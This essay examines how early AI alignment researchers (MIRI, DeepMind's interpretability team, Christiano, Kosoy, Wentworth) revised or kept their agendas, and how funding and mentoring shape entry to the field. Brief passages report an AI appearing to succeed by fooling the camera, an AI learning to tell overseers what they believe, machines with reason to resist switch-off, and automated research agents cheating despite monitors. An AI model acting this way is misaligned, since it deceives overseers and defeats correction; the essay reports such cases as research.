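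Both happened with ulcers. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, four years after Palmer's study, and reportedly had great success. He was the kind of holdout who helps a field in Zollman's model. But he could not get his results published, and the Greek authorities would not accept his treatment and eventually fined him. A holdout can correct other scientists only if they see the results. In the invented run, Ana rescued the antibiotic only because Ben and Cara saw what happened to her patients.

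Some control over posts is compatible with variety and may even be necessary for it, because a holdout's approach will end with her career if she can't hire or train anyone. If a field has ten departments that each hire for themselves, a holdout who runs one can keep her approach alive there while the other nine choose their own. But if a national panel approves every post and her allies hold most of the seats, they can impose one approach on all ten. The weak signs of closure that Azoulay and colleagues found after the deaths of highly cited stars concern control more like the panel's than a single department's.

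A field can also get variety without relying on anyone's stubbornness. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that the spread of effort depends on institutions as well as on an invisible hand. A funder could, for example, reserve some money for an unpopular approach without giving its supporters a vote on everyone else's grants. The funder would still need a way to end this support, since *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that the mechanisms that maintain variety can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

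### What good experiments change

Holdouts help or harm a field less when experiments give clear and frequent results. In the network models, a group with good data finds the better method without stubborn members. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a modest bias can't keep out candidates whose work is plainly better. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) argues that physicists soon took Planck's own quantum theory seriously, without waiting for its opponents to die, because a surprising experimental result had made the theory necessary.

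When results are noisy or slow to arrive, a holdout is more useful as a researcher but also more dangerous as a gatekeeper. The field is more likely to abandon a good approach after a run of bad luck, so it gains more from someone who keeps working on it. It is also less able to tell good candidates from bad ones, so a judge's preference for her own approach has more influence over who gets a post.

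Better experiments help only if the people who judge careers pay attention to them. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of the illness with those bled later. Far more of those bled early died, which was hard to explain if bleeding helped. According to Michaillat, neither this result nor more conclusive ones from John Hughes Bennett in Edinburgh had much effect on practice. Many physicians thought that treating a patient on the basis of statistics about strangers betrayed their duty, and they promoted colleagues for skill in the existing treatments.

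## How have alignment's early specialists responded when their approaches were questioned?

Of five early alignment researchers and groups with well-documented histories, three made large changes when their approaches ran into trouble, and two kept to their programmes. The two who continued had met criticism but no experiment that clearly went against them, so they weren't necessarily more stubborn than the others.

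### A field where ten years is a long career

The number of people working full-time at organisations that do technical AI safety research, a slightly wider category than alignment, doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Such counts miss many university researchers. Growth since 2010 has averaged about 21% a year. At that rate, even if nobody has ever left, at most 39% of the people in the field can have been there for five years, and at most 15% for ten.

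Many people work on AI safety or AI ethics only briefly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined co-authorship in the two fields. Only 4,564 authors, about 22% of the total, had more than one paper in the collection.

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers early that year. Most were under 30, and about 40% had been involved for two years or more. If the field grew by 21% a year, that share could have been as high as 68%, so either many people had left or the survey reached too many newcomers. Berg and colleagues recruited through a post on the web forum LessWrong and offered a $40 charitable donation for each response, which busy senior people may have ignored. Even so, 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

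More recent figures on age come from MATS, a programme that pairs people entering the field with established researchers. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview from The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd of MATS says the median age of its fellows is 27. About 15% already have a doctorate, 20% have no first degree, and the oldest recent fellow was between 55 and 60. These are trainees, so the field as a whole must be somewhat older. But the interviewer points out that Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who did much to define research on the inner workings of AI models, entered the field very young and are still quite young.

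"Senior" in alignment therefore describes what someone does more than how long they have done it. MATS Research, which interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, uses the word for people who can set a research agenda and work without supervision. A researcher with ten years' experience would be mid-career in biology but is a veteran in alignment. She may have the influence of a star scientist without the long career, and she may have little sunk expertise, because many of the field's methods are only a few years old. Alignment's leaders should still be fairly flexible if long practice with one method is what makes scientists inflexible, but they could already be inflexible if the cause is reputation.

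### What five cases can show

The five cases are people or groups that published a research agenda, meaning a named programme of problems and methods to pursue over years, and later faced a public negative result or sustained criticism. They are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth.

Three of the five changed direction. Even if they were a random sample of early specialists, that would be compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%. They aren't a random sample, because people who explain their changes of mind in public are easier to study than people who quietly drop or continue a project. The cases are enough to refute the claim that early specialists never change, and they show what reasons people give. But there is no comparison group of junior researchers who faced the same setbacks,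 so we can't tell from these cases whether seniority made anyone slower to change.

The kind of change also matters. A researcher can change method, as the protein biologist would by taking up the microscope; change field, for example from mathematics to policy; or leave research altogether. Only a change of method shows that she thinks her old question still deserves research and that another approach will answer it better.

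### MIRI gives up on its own solution

MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, long before most AI researchers were interested in the dangers of advanced AI. By its own account, MIRI has changed its focus several times. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build a community of people interested in these risks. In 2013 it turned to "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on a set of research directions that needed much more engineering.

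One problem in agent foundations is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because it assumes a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published a solution called logical induction. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market, and guarantees that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm is far too slow to run in practice.

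In the same year, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked technical reviewers to assess some of MIRI's earlier papers. It published strong reservations about the research but still gave MIRI a grant. In 2017 it gave a much larger one, partly because a reviewer thought highly of logical induction. MIRI did not abandon agent foundations in response to the criticism. It later gave up on the engineering work by its own judgement. In late 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this work had largely failed and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue.

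The largest change came later, when MIRI (2024) announced that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It also thought the release of ChatGPT had made people more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) therefore named public communication and policy as the organization's top priority, in the hope that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless an international effort suspended that development.

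MIRI thus changed its work almost completely while becoming more confident in its central belief. Its failures are some evidence that alignment is hard, but the evidence is weak, because an approach can also fail on a tractable problem. Suppose someone thinks the problem is equally likely to be tractable or too hard to solve in time. If MIRI's programme had a 95% chance of failing on a problem that was too hard and an 80% chance on a tractable one, its failure should raise their probability that the problem is too hard only from 50% to 54%. MIRI's case for pessimism must therefore rest mostly on other arguments. Christiano, who shares many of MIRI's worries, replied in 2022 to Yudkowsky's essay setting out these arguments. He thought Yudkowsky raised many good points but drew much stronger conclusions than his arguments supported.

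A reader who welcomed the announcement by MIRI (2024) asked whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could move to policy and outreach, which might need quite different skills. The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, did not make that move and left MIRI in mid-2024 to continue its research independently. MIRI meanwhile set up new teams for communications and technical governance. That December, a member of the communications staff wrote in reply to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

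A count of organisations would therefore record a conversion, even though several of the mathematicians left and kept doing mathematics. This is a small example of how replacement can look like conversion, although here it happened through departures rather than deaths.

MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, were among those who changed. They turned from research to persuasion and in 2025 published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky was known at least as much for his warnings as for MIRI's theorems, so he could give up the research and keep the reputation he had built. His change is therefore compatible with the idea that reputation ties people to an approach, even though that idea implies that a founder should be the last to leave.

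### DeepMind tests its own favourite tool

Google DeepMind's case is the clearest of the five, because its interpretability team designed a test that its own method could fail. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. A language model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers called activations. Each number helps represent many concepts, so it rarely means anything to a person on its own.

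A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to translate activations into concepts. It rewrites each list *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant, the *d*s are fixed directions that the network has learned, and the *f*s are the strengths of those directions in this piece of text. Training rewards the network for reproducing *x* closely while keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero. Researchers hope that each *f* that isn't zero will then correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of cake. These strengths are called latents.

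In a 2024 update, the team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study how they work. By 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were worried that nobody could check the results, since there is no list of a model's true concepts to compare them with. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already be able to do something that simpler tools couldn't.

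They chose a task on which they expected it to have an advantage. The task was to detect requests for help with something harmful, including requests disguised by a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The rival tool was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold.

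| What the detector used | Result |
|---|---|
| All the activations, in a linear probe | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts |
| One latent from the autoencoder | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 latents | Fitted the training prompts, but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones |
| The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, in a linear probe | Clearly worse than the first probe on unfamiliar prompts |

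The last row used the same kind of probe as the first, so the autoencoder must have discarded some of the information the probe needed. The team suspected that its autoencoders' training data had included too few conversations, but training them further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoders did quickly reveal accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as punctuation, which the team then removed. Smith and colleagues thought that simpler methods might have found these too.

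The DeepMind team called the results disheartening but wrote that these alone would not have changed their direction. They were persuaded because other projects had found similar problems and clear successes were rare. An expert with strong prior evidence should need several such results to change course, where a novice might need one. However, the results weren't all independent. Two members of the DeepMind team co-authored *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which matched the autoencoders' apparent successes with simpler methods.

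Those researchers had an interest in the opposite result. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly misled the team, then disappeared once it found a strong, simple method to compare them with. The team wrote, "We really wanted SAEs to win!"

Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders lower priority without abandoning them. They turned to comparing a model before and after further training, and to studying models that were deliberately trained to deceive or that reason at length before answering. They also suggested that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders and related tools such as transcoders. Anthropic, a rival AI company, disagreed at least in practice, publishing detailed studies based on transcoders that same month.

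Other critics thought DeepMind's change was too small. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole attempt to understand models piece by piece had produced little after years of work. The DeepMind team moved somewhat in that direction at the end of the year, announcing that it would choose projects for their practical use and no longer try to explain completely how a model works.

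This is good evidence that prominent researchers can test their own method fairly and act on the result, but it is a fairly easy case. Researchers had been applying sparse autoencoders to language models only since about 2023, so the team was giving up a year or two of specialised work, compared with the biologist's twenty-five. Its members kept their jobs and could use most of their skills on the new projects. The simpler tool also needed few resources and already worked, so they didn't have to spend two years producing little while learning it.

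### Christiano and the search for failures

Paul Christiano has changed methods several times, usually after finding a weakness in the last one himself. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he led a study that taught AI systems from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second model learned to give each clip a score *r*, chosen so that

chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(*r*(A)) / (e^(*r*(A)) + e^(*r*(B)))

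and the system then learned to behave in ways that earned high scores. About 900 such choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Companies later used versions of this method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into chatbots.

The method can reward a system for only appearing to succeed. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it looked like it was holding it. People will find such tricks harder to spot as the tasks get harder.

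Christiano's proposed remedy was iterated amplification. A person facing a hard question splits it into easier ones and gives them to copies of an AI assistant. The assistant then learns to produce the team's answer in one step, and the person uses copies of this improved assistant on still harder questions. In 2018 Yudkowsky published a long critique, in which he doubted that many copies of a limited but safe assistant could combine into something highly capable and still safe.

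By 2021 Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which concentrated on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. For example, an AI might guard a diamond and answer questions about it. If a thief swaps the diamond for a screen showing a picture of one, and the AI's internal workings register the theft, people who judge its answers only by what the cameras show will still reward it for saying the diamond is safe. The AI may therefore learn to predict what people would believe, even though they want it to report what it knows. The center offered prizes for solutions and paid for many useful proposals, but none solved the problem.

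Christiano and his colleagues then turned to heuristic arguments, a way of estimating how a system will behave when no proof is possible. The method is to assume that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection, and then correct the estimate. They hoped it could reveal when an AI had given a familiar-looking answer for an unfamiliar reason, as the guard would after the theft.

These changes are less like Kuhn's conversions than they look. In 2021, Christiano had described his method as proposing an approach, looking for any plausible story in which it fails, and starting again if he finds one. Someone who works this way will change approaches often without being strongly committed to any of them. But he may also abandon ideas that would have worked in practice, because a story about failure is much easier to produce than an experiment.

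Christiano disagreed with another criticism from some people in the field, that human feedback had mainly made chatbots profitable and sped up dangerous competition. In January 2023 he replied that the research's benefits had probably outweighed the harm, since later alignment methods needed a simple one to build on. By then he had stopped working on it himself, so his publication record would show a move to other work even though his stated opinion hadn't changed. He changed field in 2024, when he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. His former research center continued the work on heuristic arguments without him.

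### Kosoy and Wentworth carry on

Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth both work on mathematical theories of agents, the kind of research MIRI gave up on. Kosoy published her "learning-theoretic agenda" in 2018. She wants a theory that can prove an AI system will behave well, much as cryptographers prove that a code is hard to break if certain assumptions hold.

One obstacle is that an agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it can't store a complete and true description of that world. Kosoy and Alexander Appel's answer, infra-Bayesianism, lets an agent use hypotheses that describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probabilities instead of one, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across that set. Suppose an agent thinks a machine's chance of working is between 60% and 90%. Using it earns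 10 if it works and nothing if it fails, while leaving it alone earns a certain 7. The worst expected result of using it is 6, so the agent leaves it alone. An agent that assumed the midpoint, 75%, would expect 7.5 and use it.

Wentworth's main idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds will tend to divide the world into the same concepts. For example, the temperature of a gas summarises almost everything about its molecules that affects someone across the room, so any mind that wanted to predict the gas would benefit from having the concept. If an AI has something close to our concept of a tree or a person, it should be easier to direct it toward the things we care about.

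In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed critique of Wentworth's work. They found that he had not proved several of his main claims, had left out important definitions and had done few experiments. Wentworth continued the work, and later that year he and David Lorell published results on what they call natural latents. They emphasised that the results hold approximately when their conditions hold only approximately. The critics had asked for this kind of improvement, though he may have been planning it anyway.

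Neither Kosoy nor Wentworth has faced a result as clear as DeepMind's. Kosoy's critics mostly object to theoretical work in general, which they consider too slow and too far from the systems companies build. She has argued that theory is necessary because people may not get to learn from their mistakes with an AI more capable than they are. Wentworth thinks that much of the field works on problems where progress is easy and neglects the hard part. Both arguments could be right, but either could also be used to excuse a programme that is making no progress. It would help to know what result, by what date, would make either of them stop.

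The early specialists' persistence is probably good for the field in any case. The researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do, and least enthusiastic about theory. They also doubted that existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches. Nearly everyone was working on the popular approaches, so by Kitcher's reasoning, one more person on a neglected one was worth a lot.

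### Senior scientists who came from outside

Several of the best-known people now working on alignment came to it late, after becoming eminent for other work. Planck's principle, as usually read, would predict the opposite, although these people may be unusual among scientists of their generation. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found, in older survey data on machine learning researchers, that those with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. Because the data come from a single year, this could reflect either career length or the period in which people trained.

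Stuart Russell, who wrote the leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig, was about 54 when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. He argues that the field made a basic mistake by building machines that pursue fixed objectives, since people cannot state everything they want. A machine that is uncertain about our aims has a reason to let us stop it. Suppose it assigns an action a 70% chance of being worth 10 to us and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while letting a person decide is worth 7 if that person allows the good actions and stops the harmful ones.

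Russell revised his own textbook to criticise the approach that its earlier editions had taught. The change wasn't sudden, since the first edition, in 1995, already discussed what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. His proposal has critics within alignment too: Ryan Carey showed that a machine with a mistaken model of human preferences could still have reason to resist being switched off.

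Geoffrey Hinton's change was more abrupt. He had spent half a century on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, and had expected machines more intelligent than people to be thirty to fifty years away or more. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He said he had been trying to make computers learn more like brains, but had come to think that digital systems might already learn better. Thousands of copies of the same network can study different data and share what they learn almost instantly, which brains cannot do. Hinton changed his belief but did not take up a new research programme, and has mostly given public warnings.

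Yoshua Bengio changed both his beliefs and his work. In 2023, when he was 59, ChatGPT convinced him that human-level AI could arrive much sooner than he had thought. He also cited concern for his children and grandchild. In an essay that August, he described how hard it is for a researcher to accept that work central to his identity might do great harm. Self-justification theory would predict that this difficulty would keep someone like him from changing course, but he overcame it. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own.

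None of these men had to give up much expertise to make the move. The systems they worry about use ideas they helped develop, and none of them needed a beginner's job. Less famous people may find the move much harder. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and policy, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

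### Why LeCun's disagreement is not resistance

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who thinks their fears about advanced AI are mistaken. LeCun was 62 when Hinton left Google, younger than Hinton and a little older than Bengio. All three had worked on neural networks through years when most of the field considered them a dead end. Age, training and eminence therefore do little to explain why Hinton and Bengio came to fear advanced AI and LeCun did not.

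LeCun believes that systems that learn mainly by predicting text will not reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan properly. He proposes systems that learn such a model from video and other sensory data, then use it to choose actions that meet objectives set by people, including safety rules. He also argues that a wish to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species and doesn't follow from intelligence. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, by improving one design after another.

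LeCun may be wrong, but disagreeing with Hinton isn't evidence that he is resisting new ideas. If it were, he could equally accuse Hinton of resisting his. LeCun's career doesn't look inflexible either. He published his proposal for a new kind of AI in 2022, when most of the industry was moving towards language models, and left Meta in 2025, at 65, to start a company based on it.

A failed prediction that left LeCun's view unchanged would be better evidence. In an interview in early 2022, he suggested that no model trained only on text would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models answered such questions correctly. LeCun can reply that a model might produce the right words without understanding the physics, but that reply would be more convincing if he had said beforehand which answers would count as understanding.

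## What follows for an alignment field led by its early specialists?

Alignment's early specialists could keep other people's ideas out even if they were all as willing to change their minds as the DeepMind team was, because a star scientist can deter outsiders without opposing them. Nobody has measured whether this happens in alignment. The best evidence comes from what happened after academic life scientists died, so any claim about alignment is an inference from a very different field.

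In the life sciences, outsiders entered a subfield most readily after the death of a star who was among the most cited and best funded. They seemed to enter less where the subfield was narrow or close-knit, or where the star's collaborators controlled funding or journals. By these standards, alignment's funding and training look fairly closed to outsiders, though its publishing looks fairly open.

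### Large figures in small subfields

Few alignment researchers are as eminent as the stars whose deaths Azoulay and colleagues studied, but one might still deter outsiders from a subfield by having written many of its papers. For each star, they calculated the share of the subfield's papers that had the star as an author. After a star's death, non-collaborators' papers rose by 13% if that share was above the median and by 6.5% if it was below, though this difference could be due to chance. Even someone with a short career, unknown to most machine learning researchers, can have written much of what exists on one alignment problem.

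The life-science subfields were tiny, so the fair comparison is with a single alignment research agenda. Alignment as a whole is broad, including theorems about ideal agents, experiments on chatbots and work on computer security, but some agendas are very narrow.

Safety researchers also tend to work with one another. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that 73.5% of their collaborations were with other safety specialists, who made up 27% of the authors in its network. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. The dataset contained only papers on those two subjects, so it can't show how much safety researchers work with researchers elsewhere in machine learning.

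### Who controls the money

Alignment most resembles the closed subfields in its funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund updated on 1 November, lists thirteen funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and expects to provide about 54% in 2026. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

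| Funders | Expected giving in 2026 | Do they take general applications? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | No, though it has open calls for some kinds of work |
| OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences | $710 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | $142 million | Yes |

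The funders that anyone can approach expect to give about 8% of the money. Most other funders look for projects themselves, which favours people they already know or can easily hear about.

There are also fewer independent donors than the list suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, also provided 46% of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. Jaan Tallinn provided the rest and has offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons, which Moskovitz also supports. A researcher turned down by one of these funders may therefore find that the next one relies on the same donors.

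Alignment's leaders also have more formal power over grants than the stars who died, hardly any of whom had recently sat on an NIH panel. Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, has fifteen evaluators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people can each approve fast grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. More than 95% of the applications the fund evaluated in past rounds had already received one of these grants, so in practice those 40 people do much of the initial screening.

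Concentrated funding can bring outsiders into a field as well as keep them out. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes an initial $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant twelve days after the first conversation. If the field's money had been split among many small, cautious funders, he might never have received such an offer.

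### Learning a mentor's agenda

The mentoring programme MATS has a lot of influence over who enters alignment. About 2,200 people applied for the 120 places in its summer 2026 round, which had about 100 mentors. Each of its groups, called streams, centres on a research agenda led by one or more mentors.

Mentoring alignment fellows is a little like the system in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, in which tenured scientists train students in their own theory and then decide who gets a post. But while mentors assign the direction in one stream, fellows in several others can propose their own projects. In the largest shared stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere start by presenting projects, and whoever proposed a project usually supervises it.

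The selection process also gives people from distant fields lower scores. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* gives the formula for applicants to its experimental track:

score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplies an applicant's research skill score by 1 if her experience is directly relevant to the streams she applied to, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant. Suppose two applicants each score 80 out of 100 on every part before this adjustment. The one with relevant experience scores 80 overall and the one from a distant field scores 64. Even a perfect mark for research skill would raise the second applicant only to 70.

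That rule may be sensible for a programme whose main phase lasts about twelve weeks, because a newcomer from a distant field has more to learn before she can do useful work. But it also gives the main route into alignment its own pivot penalty for people from distant fields.

Mentors can also pass on a change of mind. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, has supervised about 60 MATS fellows. His stream now accepts whatever method suits the problem, including simply reading a model's written reasoning, so his fellows learn the approach he moved to. If mentors change their minds quickly, training newcomers under them could make the field change faster.

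### What makes alignment easier to enter

Early specialists have much less control over publication. Nine of the twelve conferences in the co-authorship study cover machine learning or language processing in general and draw reviewers from across those fields. An author who can't get a paper into any of them can still post it online the same day. Influential people may determine whether anyone pays attention to it, but they can't keep it from readers the way Lykoudis's results on ulcers were kept from Greek doctors.

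The field is also growing fast enough to add newcomers without removing anyone. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. But much of the new money is going to established people. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on alignment since the 2010s. Redwood Research, an existing grantee, will get more than $70 million over two years.

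Companies offer another way into the field because they pay alignment researchers directly, spending that Manifund's list leaves out. Azoulay and colleagues call it an open question whether their findings apply to company research. A researcher whose ideas have fallen out of favour with philanthropic funders may find a company that will support them. But a few companies control access to the inner workings of the most capable models, as a committee might control access to a particle accelerator, and such control tends to favour insiders.

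How easily an idea can be tested by experiment varies more within alignment than in most fields. A newcomer who thinks a simple detector will beat a fashionable one can test this on a small public model in an afternoon, and her lack of reputation won't matter much if others can repeat the result. But someone with a new theory of how to supervise machines more capable than people can't run the decisive test. Deterrence of newcomers is therefore most likely to be a serious problem in theoretical work and research on future systems, where they depend on the judgement of people already in the field.

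### If useful work ends in four years

Many people in alignment expect AI to take over much of their research within a few years. Coefficient has a team planning for this possibility, though the head of its AI safety work is unsure about the timing. If AI does take over that soon, the usual link between age and willingness to retrain should almost disappear.

The expert biologist can produce 10 units of research a year by staying with her old method, or 4 a year for two years of learning and then 13, so she produces more by switching only if she has more than six years left to work. If AI ends the value of human research in four years, she gets 40 units by staying and 34 by switching, whether she is thirty or sixty. Her less expert colleague, who produces 7 units a year with the old method, should still switch, since she would get 34 units instead of 28. With a forecast this short, age doesn't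 affect the choice for anyone more than four years from retirement, but expertise still does.

AI tools might also make it faster to learn a new method. If learning takes *L* years and everything else stays the same, switching produces 13*T* − 9*L* units over *T* years, which is more than staying produces when *T* is greater than 3*L*.

| Time needed to learn | Working life needed for switching to pay | Total from switching, with four years left | Total from staying |
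|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 years | 34 | 40 |
| 1 year | 3 years | 43 | 40 |
| 6 months | 18 months | 47.5 | 40 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 49.75 | 40 |

Switching is worthwhile for an expert with four years left if she can learn the new method in less than sixteen months. This is plausible if the obstacle is unfamiliar software, which an AI assistant can write for her, but less so if she needs to learn which results to trust, since that has usually taken people years of making mistakes.

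She also shouldn't treat a four-year forecast as certain. Suppose her work is equally likely to stay useful for four years or fifteen. If switching takes two years of learning, it gives an average of 105.5 units, while staying gives 95. She should stay only if she is more than 82% sure of the four-year forecast, because switching loses her 6 units if the forecast is right and gains her 27 if it is wrong.

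An alignment researcher might reply that research done before powerful AI arrives is worth much more than research done in a world where it comes late. That is a good argument, but it favours staying only if the difference is large. If the short and long forecasts were equally likely, work in the short-forecast world would have to be worth more than four and a half times as much. People who refuse to learn anything new because "there isn't time" may be more confident in their forecasts than they realise.

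Forecasts of short timelines also discourage experts in other fields from moving into alignment. If a mathematician needs two years to become useful and expects to have four, she would spend half of her remaining career retraining. This might keep out more outsiders than any eminent researcher does. Unlike an eminent researcher's influence, it would most strongly deter people who take the field's warnings seriously.

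### Automated researchers and human ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI can already do some alignment research. They gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small public models. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to two days.

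The team scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a safety test had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score combined several tests, and a method got zero if any one of the test results didn't improve or if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

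For comparison, 28 people had up to eight hours to develop ideas for seven of the ten problems, and they contributed 30 ideas. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

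Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct comparison. The agents could repeatedly see how their ideas performed and improve them, but the human researchers could not. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per problem. If the methods' scores differed only through random error, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations too high, and the best of four about one. Chen and colleagues add that their volunteers may not have been as good as the strongest researchers at leading companies.

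The agents' methods may also have done more damage than the headline result suggests. The models became worse at following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points on five of them. These methods still passed because the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the AI the agents ran on, so an independent replication would be valuable.

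Another comparison, by Chen and colleagues, bears more directly on senior researchers. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that on problems with good tests, a person who picks the method adds little to what is already published. It does not show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had first read a survey of human research.

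The agents had no reputations to protect and no years of training to give up, yet they converged on familiar approaches. On the problem of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of their methods followed the same published technique. On two other problems, they switched techniques once a different one scored better. Researchers can evidently converge on one approach because they have all read the same papers, even if they aren't stubborn. If labs give more work to such agents, ideas the field hasn't published may continue to be neglected.

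Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that in an earlier project, Anthropic's agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is one version of the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A computer can still score the answers to these tasks. When nobody can score the answer, a mistaken or dishonest agent is hard to catch. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of attempts even with monitors in place. An experienced researcher's main contribution may therefore move from inventing methods to deciding what to measure and noticing when a good score is misleading.

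### Reviewers from outside the founding network

Funders could give some decisions to people who did not build the field and do not work for its main organisations. Some evidence supports this, since outsiders entered less where the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels. But that result was imprecise and reversed for less-cited stars.

Akerlof and Michaillat's model shows what outside reviewers would need to be good at. In the earlier example with weak tests, the better theory lost ground unless at least about 24% of the judges already held it. Suppose outsiders who favor neither theory make 60% of the decisions.

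| Ability of the outside reviewers | Support the better theory needs at the start |
|---|---|
| They judge quality as well as insiders | Any support is enough |
| They detect half of the difference that insiders would | About 4% |
| They can't tell good work from bad | About 24%, as before |

Outsiders can help without knowing as much as insiders, but they do have to know something, and the best objection to seeking their help in alignment is that they may not. A professor of machine learning may see a fresh and elegant proposal where an early specialist remembers that people tried a similar idea in 2018 and why it failed. Outsiders can also be biased, for example if they think the field's concerns are silly.

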